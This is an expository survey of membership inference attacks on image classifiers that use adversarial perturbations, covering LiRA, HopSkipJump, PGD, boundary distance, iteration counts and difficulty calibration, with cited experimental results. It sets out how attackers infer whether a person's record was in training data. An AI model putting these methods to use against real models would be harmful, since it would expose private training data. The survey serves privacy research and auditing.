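# Adversarial perturbations for membership inference, and how well the attacks transfer to other models

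## Membership inference and adversarial examples

Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a machine learning model's training set. An outsider might use it to learn something private about a person whose record was in the training data, or a model's owner to find out how much the model leaks about that data. One family of attacks uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, computed to push a model's output in a chosen direction. Nearly all the evidence about this family comes from small image classifiers, which sort pictures of perhaps 32 by 32 pixels into ten or a hundred classes, so the results are a poor guide to language models and other large systems.

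Membership inference came to machine learning from genetics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008) how to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a pooled sample, even when that person contributed less than 0.1% of it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues asked whether a particular record was in a classifier's training data. They built some of the classifiers with Google's and Amazon's commercial services and could only query those from outside.

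### The membership game

Researchers usually define membership inference as a game. In the version from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), a challenger draws a training set from a data distribution and trains a model on it, the target model. The challenger then flips a coin to decide whether to pick an example from the training set (a member) or a fresh example from the same distribution (a non-member). The attacker receives this example, the candidate, along with its correct label. The attacker may query the target model and draw more data from the distribution, and then has to guess whether the candidate is a member.

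Blind guessing is correct half the time. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), which described a nearly identical game earlier, rescales the score so that blind guessing earns zero. It defines the attacker's advantage as twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one.

The attacker already has the full candidate record and learns only that it was in the training set, but that can be enough to hurt someone. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts cancer patients' response to a drug from their physical measurements. An attacker who has a victim's measurements cannot tell from them that the victim has cancer, but can infer it after learning that the victim's record was in the training data.

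Researchers disagree about how often such a case arises. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that if the training set covers only part of a population, the victim can plausibly say that the match belongs to somebody similar, and if it covers the whole population, membership was never a secret. This argument is strongest against an attacker who hopes to infer a hidden attribute from membership, and weaker for a disease register, where every record shares the diagnosis. They count that kind of exposure as a possible breach, and mention addiction treatment programmes. They also observe that most of the benchmark datasets contain nothing sensitive. The usual one is CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and an attack on it measures leakage rather than harm.

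### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much access to the target model they need. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute anything the owner could, including, as *LeakBoost* (2026) notes, the model's internal activations and exact gradients with respect to the input. An attacker with access to confidence scores submits an input and gets back one number per class, with the numbers adding up to one. An attacker with label-only access gets only the name of the top class. Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that any usable classifier has to reveal at least this much, so label-only attacks can be used against all of them.

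Opinions differ on how much access to the model's weights helps membership inference. According to *LeakBoost*, white-box attacks typically obtain stronger signals. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, call the gains marginal. They argue that the best single predictor of membership is the loss on the candidate, which an attacker can calculate from the confidence scores. Perturbation attacks also use the weights to compute the gradient, which determines how to change the input. An attacker without the weights must instead make many queries or use another model's gradient.

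### The baseline that any attack has to beat

Even with labels only, an attacker can do something very simple: call the candidate a member if the target model classifies it correctly. This works because models usually overfit to some extent, which is to say that they do better on their training data than on new data. The accuracy of the method follows directly. Half the candidates are members, and the attacker is right about those as often as the model is, at the rate of the training accuracy. The other half are non-members, and the attacker is right about those whenever the model is wrong, at a rate of one minus the test accuracy. Averaging the two gives

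attack accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

Against a model with 100% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy, the baseline attack therefore reaches 65% accuracy with one query. In Yeom and colleagues' terms, its advantage is 30 points, which equals the gap between the model's two accuracies. A more elaborate attack that also reaches 65% against this model is no improvement. The comparison matters in practice because Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that in some settings the baseline did as well as the best attacks that use confidence scores.

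### Why average accuracy misleads

Most attacks score each candidate and classify it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold lowers both. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

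Accuracy and AUROC are both averages over all candidates. Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to argue against such averages. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right about any given user with probability 50.05%. The two attacks have the same accuracy, even though A completely exposes some users and B is useless.

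Real attacks can perform like B, or worse. Carlini and colleagues tested the simplest attack on confidence scores, which flags images with a low loss as members, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. The attack was 60% accurate overall. It was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rates most likely to be members, but right every time on the 1% with the highest loss. It could therefore reliably identify only images that were absent from the training set.

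Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing a low FPR, such as 0.1% or even 0.001%, and reporting the TPR there. An attack that flags candidates at random has a TPR equal to its FPR, so at 0.1% FPR, a TPR well above 0.1% is a real signal. *Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations* (Ali, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) gives its main results at 1% FPR, which is easier to measure on a small test set but much less strict.

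How forgiving depends on precision, the share of flagged candidates who really are members. Precision varies with how common members are to begin with. If a fraction π of the candidates are members, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

If an attack finds 10% of members at 1% FPR, about 91% of the candidates it flags are members in the coin-flip game, where π is one half. That share drops to 53% if one candidate in ten is a member, and to 9% if one in a hundred is. Jebreel and Sánchez consider a π of 10% or less realistic for sensitive data. At such values, a respectable TPR at 1% FPR is evidence that the model leaks, but only weak evidence about whether any particular person is a member.

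### Shadow models and LiRA

The low-loss attack fails largely because it applies the same loss threshold to every example. A typical picture of a horse gets a low loss whether or not the model saw it in training, and an unusual one may keep a fairly high loss even after the model has trained on it. The attacker needs to know whether the loss is low relative to what would be expected for that particular picture.

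Shadow models answer that. They are models that the attacker trains, on data like the target's, to learn how models behave with and without particular examples in training. Shokri and colleagues invented the technique. They trained a set of shadow models, recorded the outputs on examples whose membership they knew, and fitted a further classifier to tell members' outputs from non-members'. That still learns general patterns for a whole class of images. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, makes the comparison separately for each candidate:

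1. Train many shadow models on random subsets of the available data, so that half of them have the candidate in their training set and half do not.
2. Query every shadow model with the candidate, take the confidence p that it assigns to the correct class, and rescale it as φ = log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one Gaussian (a bell curve, with its own mean and variance) to the φ values of the models trained with the candidate, and another to those of the models trained without it.
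4. Query the target model with the candidate and compute its φ.
5. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. If this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, call the candidate a member.

The rescaling matters because raw confidences cluster near one, and it spreads them out. A p of 0.99 becomes a φ of 4.6, and a p of 0.999 becomes 6.9. Carlini and colleagues also found that the rescaled values follow a bell curve fairly well. Suppose the "with" curve has mean 6, the "without" curve has mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the target's φ is 5.5, the ratio is e³, about 20, in favour of membership. For another picture the two curves might coincide, and then the attacker could learn nothing from φ.

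The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a theoretical reason to use a likelihood ratio. When two hypotheses are known, no other test between them finds more true positives at the same false positive rate. The lemma does not guarantee that LiRA is the best possible attack, because LiRA uses a single number from the target model and only approximates that number's two distributions. An attack that measures something more informative could do better.

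The procedure above is the online form. It requires shadow models trained with the candidate, so the attacker generally has to train new ones after learning what the candidate is. The offline form uses only models trained without the candidate. The attacker fits the single "without" curve and measures how unusually high the target's φ would be for a non-member. The score is 1 − Pr[Z > φ], where Z is a draw from that curve. The attacker can then reuse the same shadow models for any number of later candidates. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the two settings adaptive and non-adaptive in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*.

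With 256 shadow models, Carlini and colleagues' online attack found 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at 0.1% FPR, where the low-loss attack found none. The attacks differed much less in accuracy, at 63.8% and 59.4% respectively. But Du and colleagues estimate that a full CIFAR-10 run of the online attack takes about six days on one A100 graphics processor.

In later work, LiRA has looked weaker against carefully trained models. Jebreel and Sánchez got a TPR of 10.3% at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10 with the original training recipe. This fell to 2.7% with stronger measures against overfitting and to 0.5% when the target started from a network pretrained on other images, while the target's test accuracy rose. The offline form did even worse. Carlini and colleagues had reported that its TPR was at most 20% below the online form's with the same number of shadow models. Jebreel and Sánchez measured 3.3% against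 10.3% under the original recipe, though their online attack used twice as many models, and under the most careful training the offline attack was no better than chance. Most perturbation attacks are compared with LiRA, so it matters which form a paper uses for the comparison and on what kind of target.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, and deliberately, so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a well-known network's verdict on a photograph with an alteration too faint to see. To keep the alteration small they imposed a perturbation bound, r: no input value may change by more than r. (Most papers write ε for this bound, but ε also has a standard meaning in differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one training example can affect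 a model.)

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes matter by starting with a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every input by r in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by r times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 input values, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the total. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them.

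For a network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. It gives, for each input value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss on the correct label. The one-step method moves every value by the full r in that direction:

x′ = x + r · sign(∇L(x, y)),

where x is the input, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ the gradient with respect to x. On CIFAR-10, with r at 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, this single step produced an error rate of 87% in one of their networks.

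The gradient is only accurate close to where the attacker computes it, so several short steps do better than one long one. The iterated form takes a step of size α, clips any value that has strayed more than r from the original, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats:

x(t+1) = clip[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y))].

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. The result therefore depends little on where the search began, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to use it as a measurement. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

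Both methods fix r and then raise the loss as far as they can. Other attacks look for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The size of the smallest such change an attacker finds is called the boundary distance, after the decision boundary that separates inputs the model assigns to different classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the one-step method was designed for speed rather than minimal perturbations, so it is poorly suited to measuring this distance. Any measured boundary distance is an upper estimate of the true minimum, because a better search might find a smaller change.

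### Two ways to use a perturbation

Perturbation attacks on membership rest on two ideas. The first is that members may need larger perturbations before the model misclassifies them. Training lowers the loss on members and may also leave them farther from the decision boundary. If so, distance to the boundary can serve as a membership score, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker can use it even when the target returns only labels. This score refines the correctness baseline, which treats all correctly classified candidates alike. However, an easy picture may lie far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on it, and the same problem undermined the low-loss attack.

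The other idea is that a perturbed query may reveal more than the original. *Canary in a Coalmine* (Wen, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) addresses a weakness in LiRA, which queries the target only with the candidate and simple variants such as shifted or mirrored copies. Unless the candidate is an outlier, training on it may hardly change the model's confidence on it. The attacker therefore searches near the candidate for an altered input on which shadow models trained on the candidate give its label high confidence and the others do not, then sends that input to the target. The perturbation is meant to separate the two bell curves rather than to make the target err.

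Whether a perturbation made for one model works on another matters for both ideas, and researchers use "transfer" to mean two different things. In surrogate-to-target transfer, the attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate model that the attacker owns, and the perturbation also works on the target. This is often possible because models trained separately on similar data tend to share weaknesses. Wen and colleagues' attack depends entirely on this kind of transfer, with the shadow models as surrogates.

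Attack reuse is a stricter requirement than surrogate-to-target transfer. An attacker prepares shadow models, fitted curves and perturbations for one target, then applies them unchanged to another model. Ali and colleagues test this on networks trained on the same dataset as the original target. The concept applies even to LiRA, which uses no adversarial perturbation. Reuse can fail where surrogate-to-target transfer succeeds. For instance, some attacks train their shadow models on the target's own outputs, which tailors the attack to that target and may make it less effective on other models.

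## Distance to misclassification as a sign of membership

The simplest perturbation attacks test each candidate separately. The attacker searches for a change that makes the target model misclassify the candidate, records how large the change had to be, and calls the candidate a member if the size exceeds a threshold. As in the low-loss attack, the threshold is the same for every candidate, which keeps the amount of computation low.

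Choquette-Choo and colleagues justify the idea with logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. The model computes w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant, and squashes the result into a confidence p between 0 and 1. Its decision boundary lies where w·x + b = 0, and the straight-line distance from an input x to that boundary is

distance = (w·x + b)/‖w‖ = log(p/(1 − p))/‖w‖,

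where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The numerator on the right is φ, the rescaled confidence that LiRA uses. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every input, distance and confidence rank the candidates identically. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore measure distances and recover what the scores would have shown.

In a deep network the boundary curves, so the relation between distance and confidence can only be approximate. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected it to hold because earlier work had found networks to be nearly linear close to the data. But if the relation is too close, distance is only a substitute for scores the attacker can't see. Distance can outperform the loss only on candidates where the two disagree and distance is right.

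### Finding the boundary from labels alone

The usual tool is HopSkipJump, an adversarial attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020. It works roughly as follows:

1. Find any input that the target puts in a different class from the candidate. Random noise will often do.
2. Draw a line from that input to the candidate and bisect it, each time keeping the half in which the label changes, until the point sits almost on the boundary.
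3. Query many copies of this point, each with a small random shift. The labels show which side of the boundary each copy is on. Averaging the shifts, with a plus sign for copies in the wrong class and a minus sign for the rest, gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
4. Step in that direction, bisect towards the candidate again, and arrive at a boundary point that is usually closer.
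5. Repeat until the distance stops shrinking or the queries run out.

Most of the queries go into step 3. From a label, the attacker learns only which side of the boundary a copy is on. With 3,072 input values, a random shift is almost at right angles to the direction the attacker wants, and the cosine of the angle is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.02. Averaging a hundred shifts raises the cosine to roughly 0.14, and a thousand to roughly 0.4. The attacker has to make a new estimate at every boundary point, whereas someone with the model's weights gets the exact gradient in one pass.

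Choquette-Choo and colleagues allowed 2,500 queries per candidate and measured ℓ2 (straight-line) distance. Candidates that the target already misclassified got a distance of zero. They trained a single shadow model on separate data and chose the threshold that best separated its members from its non-members. They also ran the white-box search from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* as an upper limit on how well boundary distance could identify members. The label-only attack matched it with 2,500 queries.

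Boundary distance also matched an attack in the style of Shokri and colleagues that had the full confidence scores. Against a CIFAR-100 classifier (100 classes) trained on 30,000 images, the distance attack was 88.0% accurate and the confidence attack 88.1%. On a classifier of handwritten digits trained on only 1,000 images, the distance attack did slightly better, at 57.8% against 55.7%. The best argument for the label-only distance attack is probably that it was unaffected by a defence that distorts the confidence scores but leaves the labels alone. The same defence reduced the confidence attack's accuracy to 50% on both classifiers.

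The 88% is only a few points above the correctness baseline, which scored 83.5% on the same CIFAR-100 target. That baseline score implies a gap of 67 points between the target's training and test accuracy. If the target got nearly all of its training images right, the baseline already rejects 67 of every 100 non-members, and distance rejects about nine of the remaining 33. Distance therefore adds a modest signal beyond correctness, on a model that few people would deploy. The accuracy of all the attacks fell as the training set grew.

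Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimate that measuring the distance costs about $0.25 per candidate. A cheaper way to get a rough distance is to add random noise to the candidate many times and count how often the model's label stays the same. With fewer than 300 queries, this method beat HopSkipJump, which needs more queries for its search to work well. Also measuring the distance from several shifted copies of the candidate raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 91.2%, but took several times more queries.

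Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, arrived at much the same attack but assumed a weaker attacker, who has no shadow model and no data resembling the training set. Such an attacker has no obvious way to choose a threshold. Li and Zhang mainly report AUROC, which does not require one. They tested small networks with four convolutional layers on photographs, traffic signs and faces, and varied the training set size to produce different degrees of overfitting. In some cases the boundary attack outperformed earlier attacks that used confidence scores.

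The search itself adds error to these distances. HopSkipJump normally accepts any wrong class, so it can converge on a part of the boundary that is much farther from the sample than the nearest part. According to *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), this happened for more than half of the samples. The paper instead tries every class in the early rounds and continues with whichever boundary is closest, which worked for almost all of them. The resulting attack beat earlier label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, especially at low false positive rates. But it also compares each candidate with neighbouring points, so the better search does not account for the whole improvement.

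### Measuring the perturbation with the model's weights

Del Grosso, Jalalzai and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage*, expected PGD to need a larger perturbation for members, because it increases the same loss that training reduced. They used Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts its own step size and so needs no tuning for each model. The altered image doesn't have to fool a person, so they let the perturbation grow as large as the range of pixel values permits. The score is the size of the final perturbation, by default in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value. The attack needs no shadow models and no data other than the candidate.

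This score is only roughly a boundary distance, because Auto-PGD raises the loss rather than searching for the smallest change that flips the label. Del Grosso and colleagues say they want the size of a change that makes the target confidently wrong, rather than the distance to the point where it becomes uncertain.

They attacked four publicly available networks already trained on CIFAR-100. For each network, they compared 10,000 training images with the 10,000 test images, and repeated this 20 times with different training images. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance.

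| Target | Loss | Perturbation size (ℓ∞) | Perturbation size (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.7 | 84.4 | 76.9 |
| ResNet | 58.7 | 84.5 | 70.9 |
| ResNeXt | 72.6 | 89.2 | 72.5 |
| DenseNet | 70.9 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

In the ℓ∞ norm, perturbation size was a better sign of membership than the loss on every network, by 26 points on ResNet. Attackers who knew the membership of many images could do better on some networks. A classifier trained on the outputs of the network's last two layers reached 96.6 on ResNet and 99.2 on DenseNet, but only 57.9 on AlexNet. These scores are averages over all candidates. At the threshold that gave the best accuracy, the perturbation attack wrongly flagged between 20% and 33% of non-members as members, depending on the network.

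The attack's ROC curve has a sudden jump because every image the target misclassifies needs no perturbation and so scores exactly zero. A threshold of zero flags every image as a member, while a threshold slightly above zero excludes all the misclassified images at once, most of which are non-members. At that second threshold, the attack is equivalent to the correctness baseline, which flags every image the target classifies correctly.

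*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) reports training and test accuracies for three of these networks: 92.5% and 43.9% for AlexNet, 95.8% and 74.1% for ResNet, and 99.98% and 82.8% for DenseNet. The baseline alone would then have an AUROC of about 74 on AlexNet, 61 on ResNet and 59 on DenseNet. On AlexNet, this accounts for most of the attack's lead over chance.

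One can also work out how well perturbation size separates the images that the target classifies correctly. Let a be the training accuracy, b the test accuracy, and A the AUROC among correctly classified images only. A random member outscores a random non-member if the target is right about the member and wrong about the non-member. The two tie if the target is wrong about both. If it is right about both, the member wins with probability A. Therefore

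AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½(1 − a)(1 − b) + abA.

Solving for A gives about 0.75 for AlexNet, 0.83 for ResNet and 0.79 for DenseNet in the ℓ∞ norm, but only 0.56, 0.64 and 0.61 in the ℓ2 norm. These figures are rough, and Rezaei and Liu's direct measurements of the correctness baseline (70%, 66% and 72% for the three networks) do not fit the accuracies they list. Still, the difference between the norms is too large to come from rounding. Perturbation size carries a good deal of information beyond correctness in the ℓ∞ norm, but little in the ℓ2 norm, which the label-only attacks use. In the ℓ2 norm, its advantage over the loss also disappears on every network except ResNet.

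It is unclear why the norm matters so much. The attack uses the norm both to search for a perturbation and to measure its size, and Auto-PGD adjusts its steps as the loss changes. The final ℓ∞ size may therefore depend as much on the path the search took as on where the decision boundary lies.

### Scoring the search instead of its end point

Two later attacks deliberately use what happens during the search for an adversarial example. *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a trained classifier's confidence peaks around its training examples and varies less elsewhere. In an experiment with synthetic data, as examples were moved towards other classes, the target's confidence scores changed sooner for training examples than for new ones. Distance alone misses this difference, because confidence can fall steeply or gradually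 and the example can still be misclassified at the same distance.

They therefore compute a perturbation v and follow the straight path from the candidate x to x + v. At each of N equal steps they record γ, the highest confidence that the target gives to any class, and add up the changes:

score = |γ₁ − γ₀| + |γ₂ − γ₁| + … + |γ_N − γ_(N−1)|.

A high total suggests a member. If the confidence falls steadily from 0.99 to 0.50, the terms add up to 0.49, regardless of the number of steps or the length of the path. If it instead falls to 0.60, recovers to 0.70 and then falls to 0.50, the total is 0.69. So the score adds information only when the confidence rises at some point along the way. On a steady descent, the score equals the candidate's original confidence minus its final confidence, and an attacker with access to scores could get most of that information from one query.

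On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, this path score had an AUROC of 59, against 54 for perturbation size. Jalalzai and colleagues generated the perturbations with FAB, an attack designed to find the smallest one. Del Grosso and colleagues had reported a much higher AUROC for perturbation size, 77.8, on a CIFAR-10 AlexNet, where the loss scored 57.0. AlexNet overfits more, which explains some of the difference. But Rezaei and Liu list 99.4% training and 93.9% test accuracy for a CIFAR-10 ResNet from the same public collection, and at those accuracies the correctness baseline alone would score about 53. Perturbation size thus added almost nothing to that baseline, even with an attack designed to minimize it.

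Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, count the steps the search takes before the target misclassifies the input, and call the candidate a member if the count is high. (Their acronym for this iteration-count attack, IMIA, is also used for an unrelated imitative attack by Du and colleagues.) They count steps instead of measuring distance to the boundary because members and non-members were often equally far from it. The attack uses PGD if the attacker has the weights, a random search called SimBA if there are only confidence scores, and HopSkipJump if there are only labels. HopSkipJump is a slightly odd choice because it starts from an input that the target already misclassifies, so the count must be the number of rounds until the altered image meets some further requirement, which they do not specify.

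The PGD settings suggest why a step count might carry more information than a distance. An earlier version of *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a perturbation bound r of 3/255, a step size of 0.001 and a limit of 50 steps. If PGD started from the original image, a pixel value would reach the bound after about 12 steps, though PGD starts from a random point nearby. Later steps rearrange the perturbation without making it larger, so two candidates can have the same ℓ∞ distance and very different step counts.

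The iteration count is also quick to compute. In the earlier version's timings, PGD takes 33 milliseconds per image and HopSkipJump takes 3.8 seconds, while training one shadow model takes at least half an hour on a single graphics processor. In half an hour, an attacker could test about 54,000 candidates with PGD, or nearly 500 with HopSkipJump, which needs only predicted labels. Xue and colleagues did not compare the attack with LiRA, explaining that LiRA needs shadow models. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy an attacker loses by not using shadow models.

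### Boundary distance against plain loss

The white-box experiments of Xue and colleagues put the loss, the boundary distance and the iteration count side by side on twelve targets. The eight trained on CIFAR data had these AUROCs, again as percentages:

| Target | Loss | Boundary distance | Iteration count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNet | 89.2 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNeXt | 68.5 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
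| CIFAR-100 VGG | 70.0 | 64.7 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100 DenseNet | 73.3 | 66.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 72.3 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNeXt | 74.3 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-10 VGG | 65.1 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | 69.9 | 75.7 | 76.3 |

The other four targets, trained on STL-10, a smaller set of photographs, show a similar pattern. Over all twelve targets, boundary distance beat the loss four times and was slightly worse on average. The iteration count beat the loss ten times, but by less than two points on average, and a good part of that gain comes from the CIFAR-100 ResNet. When the attack sees only labels, the iteration count was better than boundary distance by less than one point on average. Apart from one exceptional result, the iteration count seems to be a small improvement on boundary distance.

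This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 results, in which perturbation size scored 84.5 and the loss 58.7 on a CIFAR-100 ResNet. One difference is the target model. Del Grosso and colleagues downloaded a network with 74% test accuracy, on which the loss was hardly informative. Xue and colleagues trained their own for 100 epochs (passes over the training data). They do not report its training and test accuracy, but an AUROC of 89 for the loss indicates that the model leaked a lot of membership information, so distance had less room to improve on the loss.

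But leakiness cannot be the whole explanation. On ResNeXt and DenseNet, the loss had an AUROC between 68 and 74 in both papers, yet perturbation size scored 89.2 and 82.8 in 2022, while boundary distance scored 66.2 and 66.4 in 2026. With the ℓ2 norm, the 2022 scores were 72.5 and 68.0, much closer to the later ones, so how distance is measured probably matters more than the target. Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who also used the ℓ2 norm, found that distance and confidence scores were practically equivalent. The large margin over the loss has so far appeared only with Auto-PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, on one collection of pretrained networks. Del Grosso and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single trained network per architecture could bias the assessment.

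Theory also gives a reason to expect distance and loss to perform about equally well. Jebreel and colleagues cite a proof that the best possible attack depends on the model only through its loss, so access to the weights adds nothing. The proof does not settle the practical comparison, because the best attack also adjusts for how hard each example is. If an attack uses one threshold for all examples, distance could still rank the candidates better than loss does, although in the experiments it mostly has not.

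### Whether distance separates members at all

Rezaei and Liu had gone further and argued that distance was useless. They complained that papers on membership inference reported high accuracy and precision, often on test sets with five members for every non-member, but left out how many non-members the attacks mistook for members. Rezaei and Liu gave their attackers the weights, unlimited queries and the true membership of up to 80% of the data. They then analyzed the images that the target classified correctly separately from those it got wrong, which removes the correctness baseline from the results.

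Distance was estimated by following the gradient until the label changed, bisecting to find the point where the two classes were about equally likely, and measuring the ℓ2 distance from the original image to that point. On correctly classified images from nine networks, a classifier using this distance predicted membership with between 49% and 53% accuracy. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, non-members were on average slightly farther from the boundary than members (53.3 against 52.6), with a standard deviation of about 16.

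There is reason to doubt those distances. The average for correctly classified CIFAR-10 training images was 51.6 on AlexNet, 51.3 on ResNet and 51.4 on DenseNet, with nearly identical spreads. The networks' test accuracies range from 77% to 95%, so their boundaries are unlikely to be equally far away. The search procedure or the images probably determined the distances, with little influence from the network. Rezaei and Liu acknowledge that a more accurate method might reveal more.

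Del Grosso and colleagues repeated some of Rezaei and Liu's experiments on the same pretrained networks, with the same five-to-one mix of members and non-members, and got different results. The results differed most for the attack that uses the outputs of a network's late layers. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, Rezaei and Liu reported 54% accuracy for this attack, while Del Grosso and colleagues reported 88%. On DenseNet, the figures were 65% and 96%. Del Grosso and colleagues do not identify the cause of the difference. They did not rerun the distance estimate, but tested their own Auto-PGD measure instead, which was 86% accurate on ResNet.

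The repetition therefore undermines the broad claim that membership inference fails on these networks, but it is weaker evidence about boundary distance itself. In the ℓ2 norm and on correctly classified images, the two papers' results are fairly close. Rezaei and Liu found essentially no signal, and the calculation above puts Del Grosso and colleagues' AUROC between 0.56 and 0.64. The label-only results also suggest a weak but real signal. Rezaei and Liu were right that much of the apparent success comes from misclassified images, and that false alarms are common.

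In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether distance adds anything to a conventional attack. They trained a classifier to recognise members from the target's confidence scores, then trained it again with the ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example as an additional input. Adding the distance raised the attack's accuracy against a CIFAR-10 ResNet from 66.4% to 85.1%. The target had 89.6% training and 67.7% test accuracy, so the correctness baseline would score about 61%. Liu and colleagues stopped training their targets once the gap between training and test accuracy passed 25 points, so these models are less overfitted than many in the earlier work.

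If distance only restated the confidence scores, adding it should have changed very little. Del Grosso and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind when they trained a classifier on six signals, including the loss and the perturbation size. It beat perturbation size alone by three to seven points of AUROC. This shows that the other signals contain information that distance lacks, rather than the reverse.

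Some of the 2025 figures are surprisingly good. On a ResNet trained to recognise places, with the weights and part of the training data available, using the distance raised attack accuracy from 54.4% to 74.3%, and TPR at 0.1% FPR from 0.1% to 49%. The 54.4% starting point was weak, since the correctness baseline would reach about 60% on the two other networks trained on the same images. An attack that flags 49% of members and almost no non-members is about 74.5% accurate, so this one seems to have recognised half of the members nearly without error and none of the rest. Distances that vary smoothly between pictures would not normally split the members like that, and LiRA found only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at the same false positive rate. The result needs to be repeated independently, preferably with the distances of members and non-members reported separately.

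## Setting the perturbation separately for each example

A single threshold is unreliable because distance from the decision boundary varies far more between pictures than training on a picture changes it. A plain photograph of a red car may lie far from the boundary in every model, including those that never trained on it, while an odd photograph of a frog may lie close to the boundary even in models that trained on it.

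Suppose the distances are these, in arbitrary units:

| Picture | Distance if it was not in the training set | Distance if it was |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 9 | 10 |
| Frog | 2 | 4 |

A threshold of 3 gives the right answer for the frog but flags the car whether or not the model trained on it, while a threshold of 9.5 gives the right answer for the car but never flags the frog. No single threshold works for both. An attacker who knew the middle column could use 9.5 for the car and 3 for the frog, and would always be right. Judging each candidate against what one would expect of it if it were a non-member is called per-example calibration. LiRA does this with confidence scores.

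Using one threshold for every picture can cause many false alarms. *OSLO* (Peng, Roh and colleagues, 2024) compared a HopSkipJump boundary attack with its own one-shot label-only attack, which chooses a perturbation for each picture separately. Both attacks were run on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, half of them members, and adjusted to flag 4.4% of the pictures, or about 88 each. Of the pictures flagged by the boundary attack, about 34 (39%) were non-members, against 9 (10%) for OSLO. Raising the boundary attack's threshold did not solve the problem, because pictures like the car stay at the top of the list. On CIFAR-100, with 15.8% of the pictures flagged, 21% of those flagged by the boundary attack were non-members, against 5% for OSLO.

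Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Chameleon*, independently found the same weakness. They report that existing boundary attacks reached a TPR of about 1.1% at 1% FPR on CIFAR-10, hardly better than flagging pictures at random. LiRA, which uses the confidence scores, reached 16.2%.

*XposedMIA* (2026) notes that non-members can, on average, lie farther from the decision boundary than members. It uses a small set of examples with known membership to decide which side of the threshold should count as "member". This corrects the rule for a whole model but still applies the same threshold to every example.

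The general remedy, difficulty calibration, predates all of these attacks. In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) attributed the high false positive rates of score-based attacks largely to the lack of calibration. To correct for this, they took the candidate's score on the target and subtracted its average score on models that did not train on it. Applying this to boundary distance is harder when the target returns only labels, because measuring each distance takes so many queries. The attacks below differ mainly in how they estimate the middle column of the table.

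### Comparing a picture with its neighbours

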